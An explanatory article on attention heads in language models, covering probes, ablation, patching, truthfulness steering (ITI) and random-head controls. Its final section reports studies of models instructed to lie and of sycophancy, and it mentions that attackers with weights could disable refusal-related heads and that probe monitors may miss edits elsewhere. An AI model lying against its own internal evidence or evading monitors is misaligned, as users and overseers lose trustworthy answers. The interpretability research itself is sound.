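# Attention heads for truthfulness, retrieval and safety in language models

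## What an attention head does and how a function is assigned to it

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and nearly every other large language model. A model contains hundreds or thousands of heads, and each one copies information from earlier in a text to the place the model is currently working on. Training sets the numbers inside each head without anyone designing its job, and researchers then try to work out what the head has come to do. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks.

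Researchers have reported that a small share of heads is responsible for particular behaviours. The output of some heads differs between true and false answers. Other heads fetch a fact from a long prompt, and removing a few others changes how often a model refuses harmful requests. If these reports hold up, a developer could monitor or adjust a few dozen heads to make a model safer, and an attacker with access to the model's weights could disable the same heads. Both uses depend on how each head's function was identified, and the methods for identifying it don't always give the same result.

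### From text to prediction

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, it may receive the name "Dursleys" as "D", "urs" and "leys". For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers learned during training. In LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023, each vector has 4,096 entries.

These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, made of many heads running in parallel, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that transforms the vector at each position separately. Only attention moves information from one position to another. Both blocks add their output to the vector they received and leave the old contents in place:

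$$x_{\text{after}} = x_{\text{before}} + \text{output of the heads} + \text{output of the MLP}$$

The running total at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that all layers use and that does no processing itself.

After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the vector at the final position with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary (it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results). This gives each token a score, or logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Since the residual stream is a sum, a logit is also a sum, apart from a rescaling step that most analyses treat as fixed. So it makes sense to ask how much of the score for a token such as "Paris" came from one head.

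An explanation based only on attention heads leaves out the MLPs, which hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, according to Elhage and colleagues.

### Where a head reads and what it writes

Take a head working at position $t$ in the text. Its output there is

$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} A_{t,j}\; W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{t,j} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_t)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

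Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and the four $W$s are matrices learned in training. $W_Q$ turns the current position's vector into a query, and $W_K$ turns every position's vector into a key. The dot product of a query and a key is large when they point in similar directions, and softmax converts these products into positive weights that add up to 1. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the query, keeps the products from growing too large. The weight $A_{t,j}$ is how much position $t$ attends to position $j$, and a mask keeps later positions out of the sum. $W_V$ turns each position's vector into a value, the head averages the values according to the weights, and $W_O$ maps the average back into the residual stream.

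In this equation, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ act only through their product, the QK circuit, which determines where the head reads. $W_V$ and $W_O$ likewise act as one matrix, the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes based on what it reads. Researchers can study the OV circuit alone by freezing the attention weights from one run of the model.

Elhage and colleagues found a class of mistakes that follows from this split. Suppose a head helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The head attends back to "keep" from either "in" or "at", and what it writes depends only on "keep". It therefore has to make both "mind" and "bay" more likely in each case, which also raises the probability of the unwanted "keep … in bay".

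Papers refer to a head by its address, so "layer 14, head 18" means the eighteenth of the parallel heads in the fourteenth layer. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads, and each head works with vectors of 128 numbers. Other models of about that size may use different numbers of layers and heads, or vectors of a different length. Counting conventions also differ. Elhage and colleagues number layers from zero, so their head "1:8" is in the second layer. In newer designs such as Llama 3, several heads share one set of keys and values, so they are less independent than their separate addresses imply. An address applies only within one model, because separately trained models have no common ordering of heads.

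### The induction head

The habit of naming heads by function owes much to the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in very small models with two layers and no MLPs. It completes repetitions, so if A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the score of B. This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier one copies into each position the identity of the token just before it. The induction head's query then matches positions whose preceding token was A, so it attends to B and copies it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a test with two conditions, both checked on a repeated string of random tokens so that knowledge of English cannot help. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's score (copying).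 On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models that had just formed such heads became better at finishing "Dursleys" and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had come before "Dursley". The same heads also took part in looser, more abstract matching, so even this well-defined name describes what a head does on a test and may not cover everything it does elsewhere.

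### Four kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence to collect is the attention pattern, which is the set of weights $A_{t,j}$ recorded while the model runs on some text. It shows which words a head attends to. This is informative for an induction head, which attends to the very token it then predicts. But the pattern covers only the QK circuit. A head's weights must also add up to 1, even when nothing in the text matches. Elhage and colleagues saw heads attend in that case to a default token with a very small value vector, so a large weight added almost nothing to the head's output. They corrected for this by multiplying each weight by the size of the value vector. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a later layer can cancel even a large output.

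A linear probe instead tests the content of a head's output. It is a simple classifier that takes the output vector $x$ and computes $\operatorname{sigmoid}(\theta \cdot x)$, a number between 0 and 1. A researcher adjusts $\theta$ on labelled examples until the number separates, say, true answers from false ones, then tests the probe on held-out examples. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) fitted one probe for every head in LLaMA-7B. The probes for many heads did no better than chance (50%), while the best, for head 18 in layer 14, reached 83.3% accuracy.

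A score like that shows that the information is present in the head's output, but not whether anything downstream uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, list ways a good score can mislead. The information may be left over from earlier processing. The probe may be detecting something that correlates with the label, such as length if the true answers in a dataset happened to be longer. A complicated enough probe can also succeed by exploiting noise. One check is to fit the same probe to randomly assigned labels and see how much worse it does. A poor score isn't conclusive either, since a linear probe will miss information stored in a nonlinear form. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses. This seems right for heads, because a ranking of 1,024 probes suggests which heads to investigate, but the top scores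 in any such ranking are partly due to luck.

Direct logit contribution takes account of both circuits. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, compute it for each position $j$ that a head reads from:

$$\phi_{t,j} = A_{t,j}\;\, u_y \cdot (W_O W_V\, x_j)$$

where $u_y$ is the stored vector for the correct next token $y$. The result is the number of points that this head, reading from this position, adds to the correct token's score. A head that attends strongly but writes at right angles to $u_y$ gets zero.

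"Direct" means that the formula counts only what travels straight from the head to the final comparison, and ignores anything that later heads or MLPs pick up and transform. The earlier head that an induction head depends on could therefore easily score near zero. Gema and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is more accurate near the output and may favour late layers. A head can also raise the score of "Rome" without helping the model choose it over "Athens", if it raises both scores equally.

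These three measurements leave the model unchanged. The remaining kind of evidence comes from intervention, in which researchers replace a head's output with something else, let the rest of the model run as usual, and see what happens to the answer.

Ablation removes a head's contribution by replacing its output with zeros, its average output over many texts, its output on another text, or its normal output with random noise added. The choice matters because later layers may never have received a vector of zeros in training, so the damage may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the lost information. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares ablation to lesion studies in neuroscience, where a deficit after damage to a brain region suggests that the region was involved. Ablating random heads provides a useful control. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large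 Language Models* (2025), zeroing the induction heads of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced the models' performance to chance at predicting a patterned token sequence, whereas zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect. The performance of a model with 3 billion parameters fell substantially but stayed above chance, so something besides its induction heads was contributing.

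Activation patching is a more specific test that uses two prompts differing in one fact, such as "The Colosseum is in the city of" (the clean prompt) and "The Parthenon is in the city of" (the corrupted prompt). *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The researcher runs the clean prompt and stores the head's output, then runs the corrupted prompt with the stored output in place of the head's own, and measures how far the answer moves back from "Athens" towards "Rome". This is measured by the logit difference, the score of "Rome" minus the score of "Athens", which doesn't change if a head raises both scores equally. If the difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted prompt and −1 with the patch, the head has restored 2 of the 7 points, or 29%.

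In steering, the researcher picks a direction in the head's output and pushes the output along it while the model generates text. Li and colleagues pushed along a "truthful" direction $\theta$ in their chosen heads, adding $\alpha\sigma\theta$ for each new token, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction and $\alpha$ is a strength set by trial and error. If the answers change, the direction can be used to control the behaviour. This doesn't show that the model normally produces the behaviour through that head, since a strong enough push might work in many places.

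Interventions give the best evidence of the four, because only they test whether the head makes a difference. They are also slow, since each head and prompt needs at least one extra run of the model, and model size has limited their use from the start. Olsson and colleagues carried out more than 50,000 ablations of single heads but none on their largest models, so their evidence for induction heads there was mostly correlational. A small effect from an intervention doesn't show that a head contributed little, because other components can make up for part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. *Position* (2026), a paper on unstated assumptions in the field, lists what causal claims from patching assume: that the chosen components cover every route by which the information could travel, that the patch itself doesn't switch on a normally dormant route, and that the score measures the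 behaviour being studied. Published studies often don't mention these assumptions.

### A head that reads the right word and writes nothing useful

The methods can give different results, as a toy example with invented numbers shows. A model reads "Mira put the key in the drawer. The key is in the" and should continue with "drawer". Its residual stream has three entries, and the stored vector for "drawer" is (1, 2, 0). Two heads in the last layer attend to the earlier "drawer".

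Head A gives that word an attention weight of 0.80, and its OV circuit turns the word into (4, −2, 3). The dot product with (1, 2, 0) is 4 − 4 + 0 = 0, so the direct contribution is 0.80 × 0 = 0. Head B gives the word a weight of only 0.20 but turns it into (3, 3, 0). Its dot product with (1, 2, 0) is 3 + 6 + 0 = 9, so the direct contribution is 0.20 × 9 = 1.8.

Suppose the rest of the model scores "drawer" at 3.2 and its only rival, "table", at 4.0, and that neither head changes the score of "table" or adds anything from the other words.

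| | Attention to "drawer" | Direct contribution | Probability of "drawer" after zeroing the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.80 | 0 | 73% (unchanged) |
| Head B | 0.20 | 1.8 | 31% |

A researcher who ranks heads by attention will conclude that head A finds the answer. Ranking by direct contribution puts head B first, and ablation supports that result because the model outputs "table" without head B. Probing might well point to head A, as attention does. If head A writes (4, −2, 3) for "drawer" and (4, −2, −3) for "cupboard", a probe can distinguish the two words perfectly using the third entry, which does not affect the score for "drawer".

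If both heads were in an early layer instead, a later head could read that third entry and use it to choose the answer. Removing head A would then do real damage, even though its direct contribution would still be zero.

Such disagreements occur in real models. Gema and colleagues ranked the heads of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B by direct contribution and then by activation patching, and only two heads appeared in both top tens. For Google's Gemma-3-12B, three heads did.

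## Heads whose output separates true from false answers

Li and colleagues trained the probe that reached 83.3% on one head of LLaMA-7B to test whether a model's activations distinguish true answers from false ones even when the model outputs the false one. If they do, shifting the activations of the right heads while the model writes might make its answers more truthful. The second half of the experiment tested this with a method called Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which produced large gains on some 2023 models. Most later evidence suggests that these gains did not depend on which heads were chosen.

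In this research, a truthful head is one whose output lets a linear probe tell true answers from false ones, whether or not the head affects what the model writes.

### Truth as the absence of common misconceptions

Most of the evidence comes from one benchmark, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). It contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, in 38 categories including health, law, finance and politics. The questions test for imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because people often write them. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The smallest version answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, which is true but uninformative. At the time, the largest models were usually the least truthful, presumably because they were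 better at imitating human text.

The questions are also adversarial. Lin and colleagues tested their first drafts on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 similar questions without testing them.

An answer counts as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions would get a perfect truthfulness score. The benchmark therefore also scores informativeness, which is whether an answer reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. A human participant with internet access gave true answers 94% of the time and answers that were both true and informative 87% of the time. The best GPT-3 setup scored 58% and 21%. Because human grading is slow, Lin and colleagues also trained a language model, GPT-judge, to label answers as true or false. It agreed with human labels 90–96% of the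 time on answers from models it had not seen in training.

"Truth" in these experiments therefore means avoiding common misconceptions. Lin and colleagues distinguish imitative falsehoods from errors such as a botched multiplication, which a model makes because it has learned too little. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model lies on instruction or agrees with a mistaken user, behaviours that researchers have linked to separate heads. Li and colleagues say the benchmark covers only part of what people mean by truth. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025), by the benchmark's makers, also calls what it measures a narrow aspect of truthfulness. The strongest model tested there, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance on a two-choice version, and the most capable models often scored highest.

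### Probing 1,024 heads

Li and colleagues paired each TruthfulQA question with each of its reference answers, on average 3.2 true and 4.1 false, to get 5,918 question-answer pairs labeled true or false. They ran LLaMA-7B on every pair and recorded each head's output at the last token, the only position where a head can attend to the whole question and answer. This gave each of the 1,024 heads its own dataset of 5,918 vectors, each with 128 numbers. They fitted a probe to four fifths of each dataset and measured its accuracy on the rest.

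At this stage, the model processes an answer that a person wrote, and the probe sorts the resulting activations into true and false. This does not test whether the same heads matter when the model writes its own answer, so that remains an assumption.

The accurate probes were mostly in the early and middle layers, with a few heads standing out in each layer. Li and colleagues also fitted one probe to the outputs of all 1,024 heads together. Its accuracy was 84.4%, barely above the best single head's 83.3%, which suggests that the good heads carry much the same information. The best head held this information in more than one direction, since a second probe restricted to directions at right angles to the first still beat chance.

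A probe that always chose "false" would be right about 56% of the time, because false answers outnumber true ones. This is a better baseline for the 83.3% than the 50% for random guessing that Li and colleagues use. A bigger problem is that the wording of the answers alone helps predict which are true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) tried to separate TruthfulQA's true and false answers using only six surface features: the number of negations, whether the answer opens with one, the amount of hedging, the number of words, their average length, and how often words repeat. A simple classifier that wasn't given the questions got 68.9% right. Most of the signal came from negation, and accuracy dropped to 62.5% without the negation count. According to the paper's project page, 25% of true answers open with a negation, against 6% of false ones.

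This is partly inherent in the subject, as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge, because the correct answer to a question that invites a superstition will often be "No" or "Nothing happens". They also audited the newer two-choice version, with 1,580 answers, so their figure isn't directly comparable with a result on 5,918. Still, the fair baseline for the best head is probably nearer 69% than 50%. Its probe may partly detect the style of a correction, which would show up in the activations whether or not the model had any information about the facts.

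### Pushing along the truthful direction

The intervention works on the 128-number vector that a head produces just before its output matrix maps it into the residual stream. Call this vector $z^h$ for head $h$, and call the head's output matrix $W_O^h$. ITI changes the attention step of a layer to

$$x_{\text{after}} = x_{\text{before}} + \sum_{h} W_O^h\left(z^h + \alpha\,\sigma^h\,\theta^h\right)$$

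The added term is the push introduced earlier (strength times standard deviation times truthful direction), with a separate direction and standard deviation for each head. For heads outside the chosen set, $\theta^h$ is zero. Since the push doesn't depend on the text, it is one constant vector per layer. A developer can store these vectors in the model's weights, which adds almost no computation when the model runs.

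Li and colleagues ranked all 1,024 heads by probe accuracy and kept the top $K$. They had no theory for the best $K$ or $\alpha$, so they tried a range of values on a tenth of the questions and settled on $K = 48$ and $\alpha = 15$. An $\alpha$ of 15 shifts a head's output by 15 standard deviations along that direction, far beyond anything the head normally produces.

There were two obvious candidates for $\theta^h$. One was the direction the probe had learned. The other was the difference of means: average the head's vectors over the true answers, average them over the false answers, and take the direction from the second average to the first. These can be very different, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a head's output has two independent entries. Between false and true answers the first rises by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the second rises by 4,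 with a standard deviation of 4. A probe favours entries that separate the classes reliably, so it weights each entry by its difference divided by its variance:

$$\frac{1}{0.5^2} = 4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{4}{4^2} = 0.25$$

The probe's direction, (4, 0.25), is almost entirely in the first entry, while the difference of means, (1, 4), is mostly in the second. If later layers respond mainly to the second entry, pushing along the probe's direction will do very little, even though that direction is better for classification.

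Something like this seems to happen in LLaMA-7B. Li and colleagues compared directions by multiplying the truthfulness rate by the informativeness rate, tuning the strength separately for each direction. The unmodified model scored 30.5%. Pushing along the probe's direction raised this to 34.8%, and pushing along the difference of means raised it to 42.3%. Random directions gave 31.2%, even at a strength of 20 standard deviations. They concluded that the direction most correlated with truth might not be the one that causes truthful text, and they used the difference of means from then on. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026), a paper on a newer steering method, still describes the same sequence of probing, selecting heads, taking the difference of means and shifting the activations.

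Two comparisons also favored selecting whole heads. Editing all 1,024 heads gave a combined score of 35.4%, against 42.3% for the selected heads. Choosing individual entries across all heads, instead of whole heads, gave 39.2%. Neither comparison included an equal number of randomly chosen heads, so the advantage might come from editing fewer heads, whichever ones they are.

### Gains, and what they cost

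The headline result was for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B that Stanford researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. ITI raised Alpaca's combined score from 32.5% to 65.1%, although the paper's abstract calls this score truthfulness. Truthfulness alone was almost the same, rising from 32.7% to 66.6%.

In other models, as the strength of the push ($\alpha$) increases, truthfulness goes up, but the combined score first rises and then falls. The prompt in these tests tells the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it is certain, and a stronger push produces more such replies. Li and colleagues leave the choice of strength to the user. Someone who badly wants to avoid false statements can increase it and accept less helpful answers.

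*LoFiT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) tested ITI on two models from the next Llama generation, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows these results beside the original ones. For the first three models, informativeness is the combined score divided by the truthfulness score.

| Model | Tested by | Truthful, before → after | Informative, before → after | Combined, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
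| LLaMA-7B | Li and colleagues | 31.6% → 45.1% | 97% → 94% | 30.5% → 42.3% |
| Alpaca | Li and colleagues | 32.7% → 66.6% | 99% → 98% | 32.5% → 65.1% |
| Vicuna | Li and colleagues | 55.6% → 88.6% | 93% → 84% | 51.5% → 74.0% |
| Llama 2-7B | Yin and colleagues | 35.7% → 52.3% | 92.7% → 81.4% | 33.1% → 42.6% |
| Llama 2-13B | Yin and colleagues | 38.6% → 46.9% | 93.9% → 78.5% | 36.3% → 36.8% |

In Llama 2-13B, the loss of informativeness cancels nearly all the gain. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) re-tested ITI on LLaMA2-7B-Chat as a comparison for its own method, TruthProbe. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, ITI raised truthfulness only from 56.4% to 57.6%.

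Even in 2023, putting examples in the prompt worked better than ITI on the base model, and it is a simpler method. Li and colleagues gave several methods the same 5% of TruthfulQA to learn from. On LLaMA-7B, prompting with those examples gave a combined score of 49.5%, ITI gave 43.5%, and using both gave 51.4%. ITI is more interesting as evidence about the model's internals than as a way to get true answers.

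The changed answers are mixed. Before the intervention, the model's answer about walking under a ladder was that you will have bad luck, and afterwards it was that nothing happens. Of 22 answers to questions on superstitions, 8 went from false to true and none went from true to false. But one of the 8 was about stepping on cracks in the pavement, where the answer changed from breaking your mother's back to possibly breaking your own leg. On opening an umbrella indoors, the new answer was that the umbrella "will not work". This is false, though it is a denial, as true answers in TruthfulQA often are. A single example proves little, but it is what one would expect if the intervention moves the model partly towards the style of a correction.

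Tests on other question sets gave conflicting results. Li and colleagues applied the shift they had computed from TruthfulQA to Natural Questions, TriviaQA and MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects. LLaMA-7B improved on all three, for example from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions. When Yin and colleagues tested ITI on Llama 2-7B-Chat, the model's scores fell on all three, for example from 62.9% to 60.6% on Natural Questions. So whether ITI brings out a general tendency towards truth depends on the model.

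### The missing control

Wang and Veitch (2025) made the comparison with random heads in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* Localization is the claim that a behaviour depends on particular components and not on others. Researchers often support such a claim by editing those components and observing that the behaviour changes as predicted. Wang and Veitch asked how strongly that observation supports the claim.

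They worked with Alpaca-7B and TruthfulQA, using 60% of the questions for training. They ranked the heads with probes, as in the original ITI experiment, and kept the top 16. They describe 16 as the original number, but Li and colleagues had settled on 48. In a model with 1,024 heads, 16 is 1.6% of the total and 48 is 4.7%.

Their first experiment used the original kind of push. In each of 16 runs, they drew 16 heads at random, computed the difference of means for each head, tried a range of strengths and scored the answers. The selected heads had a clearly higher combined score than the random ones, and the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was about 1.6 in 100 million. Random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

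Wang and Veitch noticed a confound in this apparent evidence for localization. The probe scores and the push come from the same activations. If a head has a poor probe score, its vectors for true and false answers overlap heavily, and the difference between their averages is mostly noise. The push at that head then goes in a more or less arbitrary direction, and Li and colleagues had already shown that random directions do almost nothing. So pushing the random heads might have little effect even if those heads influence truthfulness just as much as the selected ones.

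### Finding the best edit for each set of heads

To remove the confound, Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit at each location. They rearranged TruthfulQA into triples of a question $x$, a true answer $y^+$ and a false answer $y^-$. Then they applied identity preference optimization (IPO), which developers normally use to train models on human preferences, treating the true answer as the preferred one.

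Let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the original model assigns to answer $y$, and let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability after the edit. For each triple, the quantity of interest is how far the edit has shifted the odds of the true answer against the false one:

$$r_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i^+ \mid x_i)\,/\,\pi(y_i^- \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^+ \mid x_i)\,/\,\pi_0(y_i^- \mid x_i)}$$

Training adjusts the edit to minimize

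$$\sum_i \left(r_i - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that sets the target. Suppose the original model finds a false answer four times as likely as the true one. With $\tau = 0.1$ the target for $r$ is 5, which means multiplying the odds by $e^5$, or about 148. At the target, the true answer would be about 37 times as likely as the false one. With $\tau = 0.5$ the target is 1, the odds rise by a factor of only 2.7, and the false answer stays slightly ahead. Wang and Veitch tried values from 0.1 to 0.5. Because of the square, overshooting the target costs as much as falling short, so the training has no reason to keep widening the gap at the expense of everything else the model does.

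They also had to restrict what the training could change. In each layer, stack the vectors of all 32 heads into one list $z$ of 4,096 numbers, and let $W_O$ be the matrix that maps this list into the residual stream. A rank-1 update adds to $W_O$ the product of two trained vectors, $b$ and $a$:

$$(W_O + b\,a^{\top})\,z = W_O\,z + (a \cdot z)\,b$$

The update can only add a multiple of one fixed vector, $b$, to the residual stream. The multiple, $a \cdot z$, depends on the text. This is similar to ITI, except that training chooses the vector and the strength can vary from token to token.

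So far the edit belongs to a whole layer. To tie it to particular heads, Wang and Veitch wrote $b$ as $W_O\,c$, where $c$ has 128 entries for each head, and held those entries at zero for every head outside the chosen set $S$:

$$x_{\text{after}} = x_{\text{before}} + W_O\,z + (a \cdot z)\sum_{h \in S} W_O^h\,c^h$$

The trained vector $c^h$ now takes the place of ITI's truthful direction $\theta^h$, and $a \cdot z$ takes the place of the fixed strength.

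The restriction applies to $c$ but leaves $a$ free, so the edit writes only through the chosen heads, but its strength can depend on the output of every head in the layer. An edit "at a single head" therefore has 128 trained numbers that determine what to write and 4,096 that determine when to write it. Wang and Veitch allowed this deliberately because they wanted an edit as close as possible to the best one. A useful further test would be to keep the strength constant or let it depend only on the chosen head.

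### Random heads catch up

Wang and Veitch first trained rank-1 updates without restricting them to particular heads, to see how good an edit could get. These updates achieved a nearly perfect combination of truthfulness and informativeness, far better than ITI's. This weakens one argument for selecting heads. Li and colleagues had found that intervening on all heads worked worse than intervening on a few, but this was evidently due to their method of intervention.

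Trained edits to the 16 selected heads, 1.6% of the total, worked about as well as edits to all the heads. By the usual standard, that would be very strong evidence that truthfulness resides in those 16 heads.

Wang and Veitch then trained edits for the same sets of 16 random heads that had failed in the first experiment. These edits often did as well as those for the selected heads. Only the quality of the edit differed between the two experiments, so the earlier failure is weak evidence about the heads themselves.

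One could object that a trained edit could produce almost any behaviour through 16 heads. The objection would be stronger with 48 heads, as in the original, since a random set of 48 is more likely to include some useful ones. The smaller number makes the success of the random sets more surprising, but it also means the first experiment doesn't show how the original push would have done with 48 random heads.

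Wang and Veitch answered the objection by testing edits to one head at a time. They drew 24 heads at random and trained an edit for each. Five matched the unrestricted edit, and none of those five heads had a high probe score. If that proportion held across the model, about 200 of the 1,024 heads would each be sufficient on their own, although with only 24 draws the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 430. Truthfulness can therefore be controlled from more than one head, and a head doesn't need a high probe score to work.

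The other 19 heads fell short, so location makes some difference. A head's layer may matter, or what its output matrix can write. The property ITI uses to select heads does not distinguish the five from the rest.

### The advantage that remains

With trained edits, the 16 selected heads kept a small lead over random heads on one measure, TruthfulQA's multiple-choice format, although the lead was smaller than with the original push. In this format, the model doesn't write an answer. The researcher computes the probability it assigns to each reference answer and checks whether a true one has the highest probability.

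Yin and colleagues found something similar a year earlier. Their method also trains a vector to add to each chosen head, using a preference objective for TruthfulQA. They compared several ways of choosing the heads. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the true answer was the most probable.

| Model | No edit | Trained edit, random heads | Trained edit, heads chosen by probe |
|---|---|---|---|
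| Gemma-7B | 31.5% | 55.2% | 56.7% |
| Llama 2-7B | 28.4% | 46.6% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2-13B | 29.1% | 54.3% | 56.5% |

In Gemma-7B and Llama 2-13B, random heads give more than 90% of the improvement. In Llama 2-7B they give less than two thirds, leaving a gap of 10.5 points that is hard to dismiss. Yin and colleagues interpreted their results as support for localization. They also found that heads chosen for a different task could be up to 10 points worse on TruthfulQA than heads chosen for TruthfulQA, and in Llama 2-13B even worse than random ones. But their head-selection experiments measured only multiple-choice accuracy, the measure on which Wang and Veitch also see a difference.

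The format has a known flaw, but it probably doesn't explain the lead. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the question. One trick is to pick the odd one out when several wrong options paraphrase each other. This requires seeing all the options together, so it wouldn't work in the experiments on heads, where the model processes each answer separately. Surface cues within a single answer, such as an opening "No", could still contribute, because a probe can use them to select heads and the same cues recur in the test answers.

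Wang and Veitch suggest another interpretation. A model can assign a true answer a higher probability than a false one and still write neither, because both are improbable compared with what it would write on its own. The selected heads might therefore be specially connected to how the model ranks given answers, but not to what it writes. They add that their results aren't rigorous evidence even for this.

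### What follows for localization

In the weakest sense, the claim that truthfulness is localized in 16 heads means only that editing those heads can change how truthful the answers are. The experiments confirm this, but it is also true of many random sets of heads. A stronger claim is that the behaviour depends on those heads and not on others. The success of the edit is no evidence for this, since edits elsewhere work equally well. Wang and Veitch say they see no useful sense of localization in which the chosen location is only as good as a random one.

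I think a successful optimized edit at a random head doesn't show that the head normally has anything to do with truth, because training the edit may create a route to truthful answers that the unmodified model never uses. Defenders of truthful heads can reasonably make this point, but it applies equally to the selected heads. If a successful edit doesn't show what a head normally does, then ITI's success doesn't show it either, and the claim that the selected heads are truthful again rests on the probes.

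The benchmark may also have made the task easy. If true answers in TruthfulQA differ from false ones largely by denying the question's premise, an edit only has to make the model more inclined to answer "No" or "Nothing happens", and many heads could probably do that. A behaviour that required different facts for different questions might be harder to control by editing random heads. Wang and Veitch studied one 7-billion-parameter model and one benchmark, so it is unknown how often random heads would do as well for other behaviours.

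However, one case is enough to support their general point that a successful edit can't establish a localization claim by itself, because an edit can work exactly as the claim predicts even when the claim has no support. They note that researchers had found a similar mismatch for stored facts, where the method meant to locate a fact in a model's MLP layers didn't help them choose which layer to edit to change it. A convincing study would at least compare the chosen heads with random ones, using the best available edit for each.

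A developer who monitors a model with probes on the top 16 heads may well catch many false answers, at least of the kind found in TruthfulQA. But if a change at an unrelated head can make the model's answers more or less truthful, those probes could miss the change.

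## Heads linked to lying and to agreeing with a mistaken user

A model that answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia may have learned the wrong fact, or it may have learned the right one but be following an instruction to lie. It may also be agreeing with a user who added "I think it's Sydney". A truthfulness benchmark gives all three answers the same score, although they have different causes and might involve different heads.

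In this literature, a model has a false belief if its activations favour the wrong answer, and it lies if it outputs an answer that its activations mark as false. Neither term implies conscious intention. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Ren and Guo, 2023) similarly distinguishes a truthful model, which avoids asserting falsehoods, from an honest one, which avoids asserting what it doesn't "believe".

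Sycophancy, or giving in to a user's wrong opinion, could work in two ways. The user's remark might change which answer the activations favour, or the activations might still mark the user's claim as false while the model agrees with it. In the second case, a developer could in principle use the activations to detect the error as the model agrees.

### Turning a lying run honest

Campbell and colleagues gave Llama 2-70B-chat true-or-false statements so easy that the 7-billion-parameter version judged them correctly with more than 85% confidence. With the best system prompts, the larger model got over 95% right when told to be honest and under 5% right when told to lie. Guessing would get about half of them right, so to be wrong more than 95% of the time, the model has to work out the answer and then output the opposite.

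Linear probes showed roughly where the reversal happens. In the early and middle layers, some probes trained on honest runs were about 90% accurate on lying runs too. After about layer 23, the accuracy of many fell to as little as 10%, so they were mostly classifying true statements as false and false ones as true.

Campbell and colleagues then patched heads from an honest run into a lying run, over the last 25 tokens of the prompt. Patching all 320 heads in layers 19 to 23 (of 80) raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. To find which of these heads mattered, they patched all but one, leaving out a different head each time, and kept the heads whose omission lowered accuracy. This gave 46 heads, or 0.9% of the network's heads. On the full set of science statements, patching these 46 produced 83% accuracy, compared with 64% for all 320, perhaps because some of the other heads work against the correction.

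The selection was rough. It used 50 statements, so a head qualified if leaving it out reduced the number of correct answers by just one. The paper also does not compare the 46 heads with 46 random heads from the same layers, the kind of control that Wang and Veitch later applied to truthful heads. But the 46 heads did work on material not used to select them. With a different lying prompt, patching them raised accuracy on statements about companies from 0.8% to 98.4%. Results elsewhere were weaker. With the original prompts, the patched model got only 40% right on inventions and 46% on chemical elements, both below chance.

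Patching the 46 heads at only the last token gave 8.8% accuracy on the science statements, but patching them over the last 15 tokens gave 70.4%. A researcher who patched only the last token, where many studies take their measurements, would have concluded that these heads have little effect.

It is also unclear whether the heads have anything to do with lying as such. Campbell and colleagues say the reversal could concern truth, intent, the answer tokens or something harder to name. A newer study, *Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the reversal may be quite general. It compares the direction from false to true statements at every layer under honest and lying prompts. The two directions were nearly parallel in the early layers where true and false statements first separate, but nearly opposite by the late layers. The same thing happened on a task with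 no falsehoods, in which Alice and Bob sit facing each other, so that a plant on Alice's left is on Bob's right. The model's left–right direction reversed when the question was about Bob's view.

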